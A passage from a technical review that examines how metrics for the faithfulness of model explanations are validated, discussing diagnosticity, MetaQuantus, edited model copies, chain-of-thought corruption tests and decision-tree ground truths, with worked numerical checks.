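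The very low figures for "most informative token" are mostly due to ties. The metric can only be 0 or 1, so it usually gives both explanations a 0, which Chan and colleagues count as a failure. If each tie counted as half a success, the metric's average for BERT could be as high as 54%. That is still poor, but it is close to chance and doesn't suggest that the metric favours random scores.

The correlation metric has an unfair advantage on the pairs that come from Word Omission. As its formula is written, the metric compares each word's score with the probability after removing that word alone. Word Omission computes its scores from that same probability, so it always gets a perfect 1. Since it supplies about a sixth of the pairs, the metric's 66.9% for BERT implies only about 60% on the other five explainers.

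Chan and colleagues do not estimate ε, but presume that it is small because the explainers use the model and the random scores do not. Its size depends on the length of the text. Suppose an explainer's scores have a correlation of 0.2 with the true importances. Random scores will exceed that correlation by chance about 20% of the time in a sentence of 20 words, but only about 0.3% of the time in a review of 193 words. This may partly explain why comprehensiveness and sufficiency did better on IMDB than on SST with both models.

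Random scores can also differ from real ones in ways unrelated to the model. Scores drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 are fairly spread out, while many explainers concentrate importance on a few words, so a metric that measured only concentration could distinguish the two. Four of the six metrics use only the order of the scores, so this difference cannot affect them, but the two correlations also use the scores' sizes. Shuffling the real scores, as Selbæk and Hammer later did with their curves, would remove the difference.

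### Pairs that are close in quality

Two real explainers may differ much less in quality than an explainer and random numbers. Suppose a metric's score is the true faithfulness plus a normally distributed error, and the metric is right in 75% of comparisons with random numbers. If two explanations are only a fifth as far apart in faithfulness, it will be right about 55% of the time. Averaging over many texts can still produce a reliable ranking if the errors are random, but not if the metric favours one explainer's style.

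A metric can also lose its advantage over random scores when its settings change. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, measured diagnosticity on four text datasets, using every combination of text and explainer instead of a random sample. Their normalised comprehensiveness reached only 39%, and their normalised sufficiency 35%. Ties probably account for part of the gap from Chan and colleagues' results. Zhao and Aletras treat any rise in the model's probability as no change, so if removing the top words raises the probability for both explanations, the two scores tie. Their explainers and two of their datasets also differed from Chan and colleagues'.

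They proposed "soft" versions, which set a random part of each word's internal representation to zero instead of deleting whole words. For comprehensiveness, more important words have a larger part set to zero. Diagnosticity rose to 53% for comprehensiveness and 46% for sufficiency. These figures are hard to interpret because the amount deleted depends on the size of the scores. Unless real and random scores are equally large on average, the metric may be separating them by how much of the text it deletes.

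Zhao and Aletras also found that the ordinary versions generally became less diagnostic as the explanation covered more of the text. A large random selection of words is likely to include some important ones, so a real explanation is less likely to score higher.

Other researchers keep diagnosticity but change the pairs. Selbæk and Hammer compute a similar success rate separately for each amount of noise. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) replaces random scores with written explanations that suit a differently edited language model.

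### How MetaQuantus works

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, by Anna Hedström and colleagues, takes a different approach. Nobody can verify how good an explanation is, they argue, but anyone can verify whether a change to the input or the model alters the prediction. MetaQuantus therefore leaves the explanation alone and changes what goes into it:

1. Explain a set of pictures with several explainers, and score the explanations with the metric under test.
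2. Change either the pictures or the model. For pictures, add a random number to every pixel, between −0.001 and 0.001 for a slight change and between 0 and 1 for a severe one. For the model, multiply every weight by a random number centred on 1, with a spread of 0.001 or 2.
3. Generate new explanations, score them and compare the scores with the old ones.

By definition, a slight change leaves the predicted class the same and a severe change alters it. Hedström and colleagues judge the metric by four numbers between 0 and 1:

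| | After a slight change | After a severe change |
|---|---|---|
| Intra-consistency (scores) | p-value for a shift in the scores | 1 minus the p-value |
| Inter-consistency (ranks) | share of explainers' ranks that stay the same | share of scores that get worse |

The p-value comes from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether scores have shifted systematically in one direction. It is low when a shift that large would be unlikely to arise by chance. The meta-consistency score is the average of the four numbers, and its ideal value is 1.

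Averaging p-values can lower a metric's steadiness score even when its results barely change. If a metric's scores vary randomly without shifting in either direction, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. Such a metric cannot get a 1 for steadiness, however small the variation, and its meta-consistency can reach at most about 0.875. A tiny shift can also produce a p-value near 0 if it is consistent across many pictures. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the complexity metric ranked the explainers identically before and after a slight change to the pictures, but its average p-value was 0.009.

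A deeper problem with testing the reaction to severe changes is that the new explanation can be just as faithful as the old one. This happens when noise scrambles the model and the explainer correctly describes what the scrambled model does. An accurate faithfulness metric then need not give the new explanation a worse score. Hedström and colleagues concede that scores might not always get worse in practice, and do not expect a value near 1. In a degraded series, by contrast, the model stays the same, so a noisier explanation is less faithful as long as the reference was good.

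### MetaQuantus results

Hedström and colleagues tested ten metrics on four image datasets. The table shows results for three of the metrics on ImageNet, with an average-sized modern network and three explainers. The last row is a metric they invented as a check, which ignores the image, the model and the explanation and always returns the same scores.

| Metric, what changed | Scores steady | Scores react | Ranks steady | Scores get worse | Meta-consistency |
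|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Flipping, pictures | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Pixel-Flipping, model | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Faithfulness correlation, pictures | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Faithfulness correlation, model | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Max-sensitivity, pictures | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Max-sensitivity, model | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
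| Constant scores, either | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Pixel-Flipping, the area under a MoRF curve, had the highest average of all ten metrics on ImageNet, at 0.70. It also beat faithfulness correlation on the other three datasets. (For Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the paper prints 0.530 as the average for both metrics, but the two Pixel-Flipping results average 0.611.)

Faithfulness correlation scored slightly below the metric that ignores everything. After changes too small to alter the prediction, it left no more than a third of the ranks unchanged, which is what a random ranking of three explainers would achieve. Yet it came first in Selbæk and Hammer's test, where it identified the intact explanation 98% of the time. Differences between the tests could explain this. MetaQuantus compares ranks picture by picture, and the metric estimates its correlation from random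 groups of pixels, so its scores vary from run to run. Selbæk and Hammer averaged over 200 rows of data with far fewer features.

The combined score can hide a large failure on one criterion, as it does for max-sensitivity. After severe changes to the model, max-sensitivity's scores changed a lot, but only 2% of them got worse, so it nearly always rated the scrambled model's explanations as at least as good as the originals. Its meta-consistency was still 0.60, well above that of faithfulness correlation, because it did so well on the other criteria.

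Across the four datasets, robustness metrics (including max-sensitivity) and metrics based on randomising the model had the highest averages. Localisation metrics, which check whether the important pixels lie inside a marked object, reacted little to severe changes. Hedström and colleagues suspect that the marked areas are often so large that even scattered pixels fall inside them. This would fit with the fact that these metrics reacted more strongly on a version of MNIST with smaller marked areas.

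Hedström and colleagues also used meta-consistency to tune a metric, trying 12 settings of faithfulness correlation on ImageNet. The best setting replaced 102 pixels at a time with the average value, but the 12 results were similar. Such tuning makes a metric more consistent but not necessarily more correct, and they warn that a reliable metric may not be valid.

### Later use and criticism of MetaQuantus

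Other researchers have used meta-consistency to choose metrics and to improve them. *CNN-based explanation ensembling for dataset, representation and explanations evaluation* (2024) selected its metrics largely for their high meta-consistency. In *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025), Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne used it to test a new way of putting a metric's scores in context. They subtract the score of the reversed explanation rather than the commonly used score of a random one. In the reversed explanation, the most important element gets the lowest value, the second most important gets the second lowest, and so on. In one setting, this method raised Pixel-Flipping's meta-consistency from 0.579 to 0.801.

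On two small tabular datasets, Eiras-Franco and colleagues scored every possible ranking of the features, more than 3.6 million of them for the dataset with ten features. On that dataset, their adjusted scores ordered 85% of pairs of rankings the same way as the original metric. Subtracting the average score of random explanations required more than six random explanations to match this. But the comparison uses the original metric as the standard, so an adjustment that preserves the metric's order also preserves any mistakes in that order.

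Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *Meta-evaluating stability measures*, object that MetaQuantus relies on its own rules for how a good metric should behave and reached no clear conclusion about robustness metrics. They used cases with known right answers to test max-sensitivity and a version that takes the average instead of the maximum. Both metrics gave perfect scores to a decision tree's exact explanations, as they should, but failed to detect explanations that were pure noise. This test has firmer ground truth than MetaQuantus, but it too uses only the two extremes of quality.

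### What the levels in between add

Here are two invented metrics applied to a degraded series whose last level is pure noise. Higher scores mean a better explanation.

| Noise | Metric A | Metric B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| 40% | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 60% | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| 80% | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Both metrics score the reference far above pure noise. If they do this on every input, both have a diagnosticity of 100% in a test that compares only those two levels. But B puts the five levels above pure noise, including the reference, in exactly the wrong order. Its Spearman correlation with the constructed order is −0.14, compared with 1 for A, and it orders only 5 of the 15 pairs correctly. B could be a metric that gives a high score to any explanation containing information about the model, plus a bonus for spreading importance evenly. A little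 noise leaves some of that information in the explanation and makes the importance scores more even, which raises B's score.

The levels in between require more data, because neighbouring levels are harder to tell apart, but no stronger assumption about the reference. Counting successes input by input, as Chan and colleagues do, for every pair of levels would show how far apart two explanations must be before a metric reliably ranks the better one higher.

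## Written explanations from language models: editing the model to create known pairs

A language model can explain its answers in sentences, but researchers can't mix 20% noise into a sentence as they can with a list of importance scores. Zaman and Srivastava therefore edit the model instead of the explanation. They make two copies that give the same answer for different reasons, so an explanation that is faithful to one copy is unfaithful to the other. Of the metrics they tested, only Filler Tokens beat chance on every task, and its formula makes that result hard to interpret.

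### Why noise does not carry over to prose

One explanation in their data reads "Satchel Paige professionally plays the sport hurling, not baseball". Replacing one of its nine words at random is about 11% noise. If the word is "professionally", the meaning hardly changes. If it is "hurling", the explanation gives a different reason, and if it is "not", the sentence stops making sense. The amount of noise is a poor guide to how much faithfulness is lost, so adding noise doesn't produce a known order of faithfulness to test a metric against.

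A metric could distinguish fully random text, the equivalent of Chan and colleagues' random scores, from real explanations just because the random text is incoherent. Perplexity, which measures how much a text surprises a language model, would separate the two almost every time, even though it uses no information about why the model being explained gave its answer.

### Withholding inputs from the generator

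In *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022) made unfaithful explanations that still read as English. Their model decides whether a sentence (the hypothesis) follows from a photograph (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. A separate text generator explains the decision, normally from the hypothesis, the premise and the model's answer. To make the explanations unfaithful, they gave the generator only one of these inputs.

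The researchers wanted to check their own metric, FTC, which rewrites the hypothesis according to the explanation and tests whether the model's new answer fits. If the explanation is "The dog is an animal", then "The dog is barking at the girl" becomes "The animal is barking at the girl". If the original hypothesis followed from the photograph, the new one should too. They compared FTC with two older faithfulness metrics, LAS and LRA. LAS measures how much an explanation helps a second model predict the first model's answer, with a correction for explanations that give the answer away. LRA tests whether answers and explanations are similarly robust to noise in the input. METEOR and BERTScore only measure how closely the text resembles a human explanation.

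| Generator received | FTC | LRA | LAS | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three inputs | 0.126 | 0.788 | 0.047 | 0.245 | 0.888 |
| Hypothesis only | −0.200 | 0.561 | −0.035 | 0.233 | 0.885 |
| Premise only | −0.055 | 0.298 | −0.063 | 0.120 | 0.869 |
| Answer only | −0.245 | 0.630 | 0.068 | 0.097 | 0.865 |

Explanations written from the answer alone scored best on LAS. Their wording probably still reveals the answer, since "A is not B" nearly always accompanies a contradiction, and the correction may not fully remove this advantage.

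FTC and LRA ranked the full-input explanations highest, but so did METEOR and BERTScore, which do not use the model. A metric can therefore pass this test by detecting poor text. Sia and colleagues acknowledge that the full-input explanations may not be faithful either. The generator is a separate network that receives the classifier's answer but no information about how the classifier reached it.

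### Two edited copies of one model

Zaman and Srivastava's pairs avoid the difference in text quality. Here is how one fact-checking example works, with "cricket" and its probability invented for the second copy's edit:

1. The question is whether Satchel Paige, a famous American baseball pitcher, professionally plays baseball.
2. Copy A learns that Paige plays hurling, and copy B learns that he plays cricket. Both should now answer "No".
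3. A template produces one explanation for each copy: Paige plays hurling, not baseball, or Paige plays cricket, not baseball.
4. The metric scores both explanations on copy A. Early Answering, for example, keeps only the first third of the text, "Satchel Paige profess", and measures how far the probability of the original answer drops. For the hurling explanation it drops from 0.96 to 0.05, a score of 0.91.
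5. If copy A gives "No" a probability of 0.80 after the cricket explanation, the score is 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. The hurling explanation scores higher, so the metric is right on this pair.

Diagnosticity is the share of pairs on which the metric is right. Both explanations come from one template, so they are equally fluent. The evaluator could also score the pair on copy B, where the cricket explanation is the faithful one. A metric that used only the text would score the same explanation higher on both copies and be right exactly half the time.

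The four tasks apply the same idea to increasingly complicated reasoning:

| Task | Example question | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| FactCheck | Does Satchel Paige play baseball? | Each copy learns a different wrong sport |
| Analogy (1,000 questions) | Tokyo is to Japan as Yaoundé is to which country? | One copy learns that Osaka is Japan's capital, so only "is a city in" still links the pairs |
| Object Counting (1,000) | How many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits? | One copy learns that a countertop is a fruit and a grape is furniture, so the answer is still 2 |
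| Multi-hop (200) | Are more people related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar? | Khan had seven children in one copy and eleven in the other, against Caesar's three |

The main experiments use in-context editing, which states the new fact in the prompt. The alternative, MEMIT, changes the weights in the layers that store the fact. The models are Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, both small by current standards.

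An earlier version of the paper covers seven metrics. Some apply to post-hoc explanations, which the model gives after its answer, and others to a chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

| Metric | Applies to | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Edits | post-hoc | whether the explanation mentions a word inserted into the question, if that word changed the answer |
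| Simulatability | post-hoc | whether the explanation helps a second model predict the answer |
| CC-SHAP | both | whether the same input words drive the answer and the explanation |
| Early Answering | chain of thought | drop in the answer's probability when only the first third of the text remains |
| Filler Tokens | chain of thought | the same drop when three dots replace every character |
| Adding Mistakes | chain of thought | the same drop when a word becomes its opposite |
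| Paraphrasing | chain of thought | 1 minus the drop when another model rewords the text |

The published version leaves out Counterfactual Edits because that metric requires the model to write a new explanation after each change to the question, so it cannot use the prepared pairs.

### Results

Each cell gives the published diagnosticity for Qwen first and Gemma second, with 0.5 as the chance level:

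| Metric | FactCheck | Object Counting | Analogy | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler Tokens | 0.828 / 0.893 | 0.630 / 0.843 | 0.561 / 0.810 | 0.682 / 0.585 |
| Early Answering | 0.756 / 0.838 | 0.566 / 0.724 | 0.534 / 0.859 | 0.468 / 0.435 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.534 / 0.427 | 0.614 / 0.579 | 0.590 / 0.639 | 0.542 / 0.402 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.442 / 0.488 |
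| Paraphrasing | 0.556 / 0.525 | 0.425 / 0.385 | 0.535 / 0.430 | 0.448 / 0.525 |
| CC-SHAP, post-hoc | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.438 / 0.658 |
| Simulatability | 0.501 / 0.507 | 0.499 / 0.500 | 0.501 / 0.501 | 0.502 / 0.512 |

Filler Tokens is significantly above 0.5 in all eight cases. Of the 56 results, 16 are at or below 0.5. The earlier version concluded that all the metrics often fail to beat a random baseline, while the published abstract emphasises the variation between tasks and models and the lead of Filler Tokens. (Zaman and Srivastava write that every other metric fails to beat chance significantly on Multi-hop. But post-hoc CC-SHAP's 0.658 with Gemma is more than four standard errors above 0.5 for 200 questions.)

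The metrics that corrupt the chain of thought originally measured only whether the answer changed. Zaman and Srivastava compared these binary versions with continuous ones that use the change in probability. The continuous versions did better in 12 of 16 comparisons with Qwen. The largest gain was for Filler Tokens on FactCheck, from 0.500 to 0.828, and the largest loss was for Paraphrasing on Object Counting, from 0.531 to 0.425.

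### Ties and chance

The binary results depend heavily on how the evaluator counts ties. In the earlier version, a metric was right only if the faithful explanation had a strictly higher score, so every tie was a failure. The published version gives half a point for a tie. Here is the effect on three invented metrics that return only 0 or 1. The first two are random, and the third gives a 1 to 10% of faithful explanations and 1% of unfaithful ones:

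| Metric | Right | Tied | Wrong | Ties as failures | Ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 in 10% of cases | 9.0% | 82.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% | 50.0% |
| Random, 1 in 50% of cases | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Informative | 9.9% | 89.2% | 0.9% | 9.9% | 54.5% |

Under the strict rule, a random binary metric cannot exceed 25%, so 50% is the wrong baseline. Giving half a point for a tie restores the 50% baseline but can make an informative metric look weak. The third metric is right in 92% of the cases where it scores the two explanations differently, so reporting the share of ties alongside the diagnosticity would help.

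Simulatability scores on real data show the difference. For Qwen on FactCheck, the metric's diagnosticity was 0.018 in the earlier version and 0.501 in the published one. If both figures come from the same comparisons, about 97% of the pairs were ties. Ties are expected because both explanations in a pair support the same answer, so they help a second model predict it equally well. Simulatability can't detect a wrong reason for the right answer, which is different from reversing the order of the explanations, as 0.018 might suggest it does.

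Under the tie rule, the binary Filler Tokens metric has a diagnosticity of exactly 0.500 on FactCheck, most likely because nearly every pair tied. The continuous version improves on it mainly by separating pairs that the binary version scored as ties.

### The sign of the change

A less conspicuous revision may have decided which metric won. The earlier version measured the absolute size of the change in probability, and the published one uses the signed change, so a rise lowers the score for Filler Tokens and Adding Mistakes and raises it for Paraphrasing. These are the results for Qwen under each rule, although other details may have changed between the versions too:

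| Metric | Rule | FactCheck | Analogy | Object Counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler Tokens | absolute | 0.299 | 0.229 | 0.330 | 0.520 |
| Filler Tokens | signed | 0.828 | 0.561 | 0.630 | 0.682 |
| Paraphrasing | absolute | 0.509 | 0.711 | 0.741 | 0.525 |
| Paraphrasing | signed | 0.556 | 0.535 | 0.425 | 0.448 |

Suppose copy A gives "No" a probability of 0.96 after the faithful explanation, 0.60 after the unfaithful one, which contradicts the copy's edit, and 0.90 after a row of dots. The signed Filler Tokens scores are then 0.06 for the faithful explanation and −0.30 for the unfaithful one, which ranks them correctly. Taking absolute values gives 0.06 and 0.30, which wrongly ranks the unfaithful explanation higher. The signed rule makes sense here because an explanation was not supporting the answer if removing it makes the model more confident.

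The absolute rule makes more sense for Paraphrasing. Rewording should not change the probability, so a change in either direction counts against the explanation. Under the signed rule, a paraphrase that raises the probability from 0.60 to 0.70 scores 1.10, better than the 1.00 for no change. Unfaithful explanations have more room for such a rise, which may be why Paraphrasing did worse in the published version. The comparison would be fairer with the signed rule for Filler Tokens and the absolute rule for Paraphrasing.

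### What Filler Tokens measures

Replacing each character with three dots turns a 67-character sentence into 201 dots, which is an unnatural input. Zaman and Srivastava also tried replacing the whole explanation with a single group of three dots. Diagnosticity rose from 0.828 to 0.948 for Qwen on FactCheck, and from 0.561 to 0.786 on Analogy. They take this as evidence that more natural corruptions make the metric more robust.

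A simpler interpretation is that, when two explanations lead to the same answer, the metric ranks them only by how confident the model is after reading them in full. The score is the answer's probability after the explanation minus its probability after the filler. If the same three dots replace both explanations, the second term is identical and cancels out when their scores are compared. This would explain why dots, stars, dashes, dollar signs and pilcrows all gave exactly 0.948 for Qwen on FactCheck and exactly 0.786 on Analogy. The small differences on Object Counting, from 0.645 to 0.669, could come from pairs where the two explanations lead to different answers.

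The Filler Tokens results show that a model is usually more confident after an explanation that agrees with its edit than after one that contradicts it. They do not test whether the model needs its written reasoning, which is what Filler Tokens is meant to measure. With in-context editing, the edit is a sentence in the same prompt, so consistency with the prompt may be enough to pass. Early Answering has a similar weakness in the Paige example, because the first third of both explanations is the same fragment.

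Another kind of experiment also gives reason for caution with metrics that edit the text. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) compares text edits with direct changes to a model's internal activations, using small Qwen3 models on a simple lookup task. Text edits overstated how much the models relied on their stated steps in every condition, and most of all on the easiest questions. The paper recommends treating scores from text edits as upper bounds. Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, still favour corruption-based metrics as one tool among several. They caution against relying only on tests that plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

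### Did the edits take hold?

The pairs are correct only if the edit to each copy worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by assuming that an edited model should assign lower perplexity to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. It did in nearly all FactCheck pairs but in fewer than half of the Analogy pairs. They suspect that the models' firm knowledge of capital cities conflicts with the edits.

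If 60% of the pairs are in the wrong order, a metric that picks the truly more faithful explanation 90% of the time will have a measured diagnosticity of only 0.42, so it will appear worse than chance. Failed edits may therefore explain CC-SHAP's strange results on Analogy, where its diagnosticity was about 0.33 with Qwen and 0.92 with Gemma. Wording may also be a cause, because the two Analogy explanations come from different templates, one about capitals and one about cities. The evaluator cannot swap their roles because the city explanation is true for both copies. The difference in wording could also distort the perplexity check.

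Perplexity would do better on FactCheck than any metric in the results table, because it identifies the faithful explanation almost every time. It reflects what the model believes, which is relevant, but it doesn't show which belief produced the answer.

Two worked examples in the paper suggest that the edits do not always control the answer. In the Paige example, the prompt still contains the new fact about hurling after the explanation has been cut to "Satchel Paige profess", yet the model gives "No" a probability of only 0.05. Either the cut-off word disrupted the model's prediction or the edit had little effect until the explanation repeated the new fact. In the second example, the explanation is that *The Hunger Games* cannot have been P. G. Wodehouse's favourite book because it appeared after his death. The model still answers "yes", with a probability of 0.59, so the explanation contradicts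 the answer and cannot be a faithful account of it.

MEMIT avoids placing the edit in the prompt, but it cannot handle the Multi-hop edits because it needs each fact in a fixed form. In the perplexity check for Qwen, it did better than in-context editing on Analogy and Object Counting but much worse on FactCheck. Changing the editing method significantly changed diagnosticity only on FactCheck.

The explanations are also synthetic and do not always match what the edited model would write. Qwen's own explanations often failed to reflect the edit on Analogy and Object Counting. Diagnosticity was generally lower with these explanations, though not significantly. If neither explanation in a pair mentions the edited fact, there may be no difference in faithfulness for a metric to detect. The templates guarantee a difference, but they test metrics on short sentences that name the decisive fact,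 which are much easier to judge than a long chain of thought.

### Damaged chains of reasoning

Some newer benchmarks damage reasoning text directly. Of these, *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026), which tests language models as judges of mathematical reasoning, comes closest to a degraded series. It starts from 450 solutions, typically 13 steps long, in which human annotators marked every step as correct. In one version of each solution, a language model rewrites a single middle step so that it no longer follows from the previous one. Four other versions are missing 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the middle steps.

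The position of the rewritten step is known from the way the test is built. Mittal and Arike used GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini as judges, all since overtaken by newer models. When shown the step and everything before it, DeepSeek detected the most rewritten steps, 94.7%, but also rejected 29.6% of the intact ones. o4-mini detected 92.0% and rejected 10.4%. Diagnosticity, counting ties as half, was 91% for o4-mini, 86% for GPT-4.1 and 83% for DeepSeek. The judges found it harder to locate the rewritten step in a full solution. The best judge, o4-mini, named the right step 68% of the time and reported an error in 40% of the intact solutions.

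For the deletions, the judges rated each solution's completeness from 0 to 4. GPT-4.1 produced the reference scores with access to the deleted steps, so only the deletion rates are known by construction.

| Share of middle steps deleted | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.82 | 3.74 | 3.39 | 2.95 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.90 | 3.86 | 3.67 | 3.29 |
| o4-mini | 3.75 | 3.63 | 3.26 | 2.91 |
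| Reference | 3.47 | 3.06 | 2.44 | 2.17 |

All three judges' average scores put the four deletion rates in the correct order, so a Spearman correlation over the averages would be 1 for each judge. But all three give scores that are too high and are poor at judging individual solutions. Among solutions with the same deletion rate, the correlation between a judge's scores and the reference scores never exceeds 0.331, and for DeepSeek at 10% it is practically zero.

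Mittal and Arike use "faithfulness" to mean that each step follows and no essential step is missing. A solution can meet both conditions even if the model reached its answer in some other way. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen et al., 2026) compares eleven methods of detecting reasoning that does not match the model's internal computation, but its labels come from human annotators, who cannot observe that computation directly.

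## Checking metrics on models whose exact explanation is known

A series of degraded explanations can mislead if its reference explanation is poor. Researchers can avoid relying on an explainer for the reference by using a model simple enough to read the correct importances from it. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) did this with decision trees. None of the four faithfulness metrics it tested gave the trees' own explanations a perfect average score. But even "exact" importances depend on conventions, which may explain part of the shortfall.

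### Models that explain themselves

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP, states that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. Dembinsky and colleagues list the kinds of simple models that researchers have used to check metrics: linear regressions, additive models, decision trees and small neural networks with weights set by hand.

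Planting the answer in the training data is easier but less reliable. If every picture of one class contains a red square, a network may learn to look for the square, or it may learn something else the pictures share. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, therefore separate tests with controlled data from "white box" tests, in which the evaluator can see how the model uses its input. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, design the data and set the network's weights by hand, so they know which features it uses.

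Planted answers and faithfulness metrics can disagree. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022), plain gradients found most kinds of planted words fairly well but ranked at the bottom on most metrics. We cannot be sure the metrics were wrong without knowing how the network used those words.

### An additive model worked in full

An additive model calculates a separate amount for each feature and adds them up. Here is an invented one for the monthly rent of a flat, with the area in square metres and the distance to the city centre in kilometres:

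rent = 200 + 10 × area + 50 × rooms − 20 × distance

A flat with 60 square metres and 3 rooms, 5 kilometres from the centre, costs 200 + 600 + 150 − 100 = 850. The average flat has 50 square metres and 2 rooms, is 12 kilometres out and costs 560. There are at least three exact answers to how much each feature matters for the first flat:

| Convention | Area | Rooms | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rent per unit | 10 | 50 | −20 |
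| Contribution compared with zero | 600 | 150 | −100 |
| Contribution compared with the average flat | 100 | 50 | 140 |

Each row has a different most important feature. The attribution for distance changes sign because 5 kilometres lowers the rent compared with a flat in the centre but raises it compared with the average flat. The last row adds up to 290, the difference between 850 and 560, so it passes the completeness check that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists.

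A metric gives a perfect score only if it uses the same convention as the explanation. Suppose the evaluator computes faithfulness correlation by setting one feature at a time to its average value. The rent drops by 100, 50 and 140, so the last row scores 1 and the middle row scores −0.29, although the numbers in both rows are correct. An evaluator who took the middle row as the known truth would wrongly conclude that the metric was broken.

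For classifiers, the scale of the output also matters. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) takes the true importances from two simple classifiers, logistic regression and naive Bayes, whose contributions add up to the log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and not to the probability p. Suppose two features each add 2 to log odds that start at 0. Removing either one lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.88, a drop of 0.10, and removing both lowers it to 0.50, a drop of 0.48. Two scores of 0.10 cannot add up to 0.48, so infidelity computed on probabilities cannot be 0 even for the exact explanation.

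### Four metrics on decision trees

A decision tree makes a prediction through a series of yes-or-no tests on single features, such as whether a pixel is brighter than some threshold. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues trained one tree on each of two sets of artificial pictures, with 50,000 pictures for training and 2,000 for testing in each set. The pictures are 128 by 128 pixels and show circles, squares and crosses, and the tree predicts a value calculated from the number of each shape. In the AIXI-Shape set the background is black, so a picture with blacked-out pixels still looks fairly normal. TXUXIv3 has a textured background, which makes out-of-distribution inputs more likely.

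The explanation of a prediction marks the pixels that the tree tested on the way to it. Each pixel's importance comes from impurity, which measures how mixed the training examples are at that point in the tree. Besides faithfulness correlation and infidelity, the test covered two other metrics. Faithfulness estimate replaces one region at a time and correlates the changes in output with the importances. Region perturbation removes regions in MoRF order and averages the drop in output. These are the means, with standard deviations in brackets:

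| Metric | Black background | Textured background | Perfect score, according to the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.787 (0.296) | 0.298 (0.340) | 1 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 0.775 (0.289) | 0.487 (0.353) | 1 |
| Region perturbation | 0.219 (0.181) | 0.233 (0.163) | 1 |
| Infidelity | 5.99 (23.6) | 8.63 × 10⁷ (1.1 × 10¹⁰) | 0 |

The best result is 21% short of the perfect score, although the abstract says 30%. Results also varied widely between pictures, with infidelity on the black background ranging from 0 to 481. (On the textured background the highest value was 4.78 × 10¹⁰. With that maximum and the printed mean, the standard deviation could be at most about 2 × 10⁹, so at least one of the three figures is wrong.)

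Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that current metrics are not reliable enough for real use, mainly because of out-of-distribution inputs. They also note that models with a catch-all class tend to assign damaged images to it. If the original image was already in that class, removing pixels does not change the prediction, so the metric has nothing to measure. They expect this problem to matter most in medicine, where many tasks have only a few classes. They recommend developing new metrics and using their trees as a benchmark.

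### Whether the metrics are to blame

The low scores for region perturbation are hard to interpret, because the best possible score is not 1. The trees' predictions never exceed ½ + ¼ + ⅙ = 11/12. If a tree predicts 0.5 for a picture and removing the first region lowers the prediction to 0, the average drop is about 0.5, and no explanation could do much better. An average of 0.22 might be close to the maximum. This average also rose slightly on the textured background, although the paper says that all four metrics did worse there.

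The other metrics use the sizes of the importances, and these are not exact. Carmichael and Scheirer class tree impurity as a proxy for a feature's contribution. Impurity describes the training data, while the metrics measure how much one prediction changes. A tree with only two pixels shows how far apart the two can be. These are its predictions:

| | B dark | B bright |
|---|---|---|
| A dark | 10 | 6 |
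| A bright | 4 | 6 |

Trees that predict numbers usually use variance as the impurity measure. If the training pictures are spread evenly over the four cells, the tree tests A first, which lowers the variance by 2.25, and then B, which lowers it by 1 among the pictures with a bright A. Impurity therefore ranks A above B for a picture in which both pixels are bright. But darkening A leaves the prediction at 6, while darkening B lowers it to 4. The faithfulness estimate of this "perfect" explanation is −1, which correctly reflects that B matters more to the prediction.

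The replacement value can also lower the scores. If the metrics replaced pixels with black, as the paper's discussion implies, they could not change a pixel that was already black. A tree may well depend on such a pixel, since a dark spot is evidence that no shape is there. The explanation then gives the pixel some importance, but its contribution relative to a black baseline is zero.

The fall in faithfulness correlation from 0.79 to 0.30 is stronger evidence against that metric, because Miró-Nicolau and colleagues computed the explanations the same way for both sets. But the trees were different, so the background may not be the only cause of the fall.

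### Extracting exact contributions

Carmichael and Scheirer avoid proxies by using models that are sums by construction:

F(x) = f₁(x_D₁) + f₂(x_D₂) + … + f_m(x_D_m)

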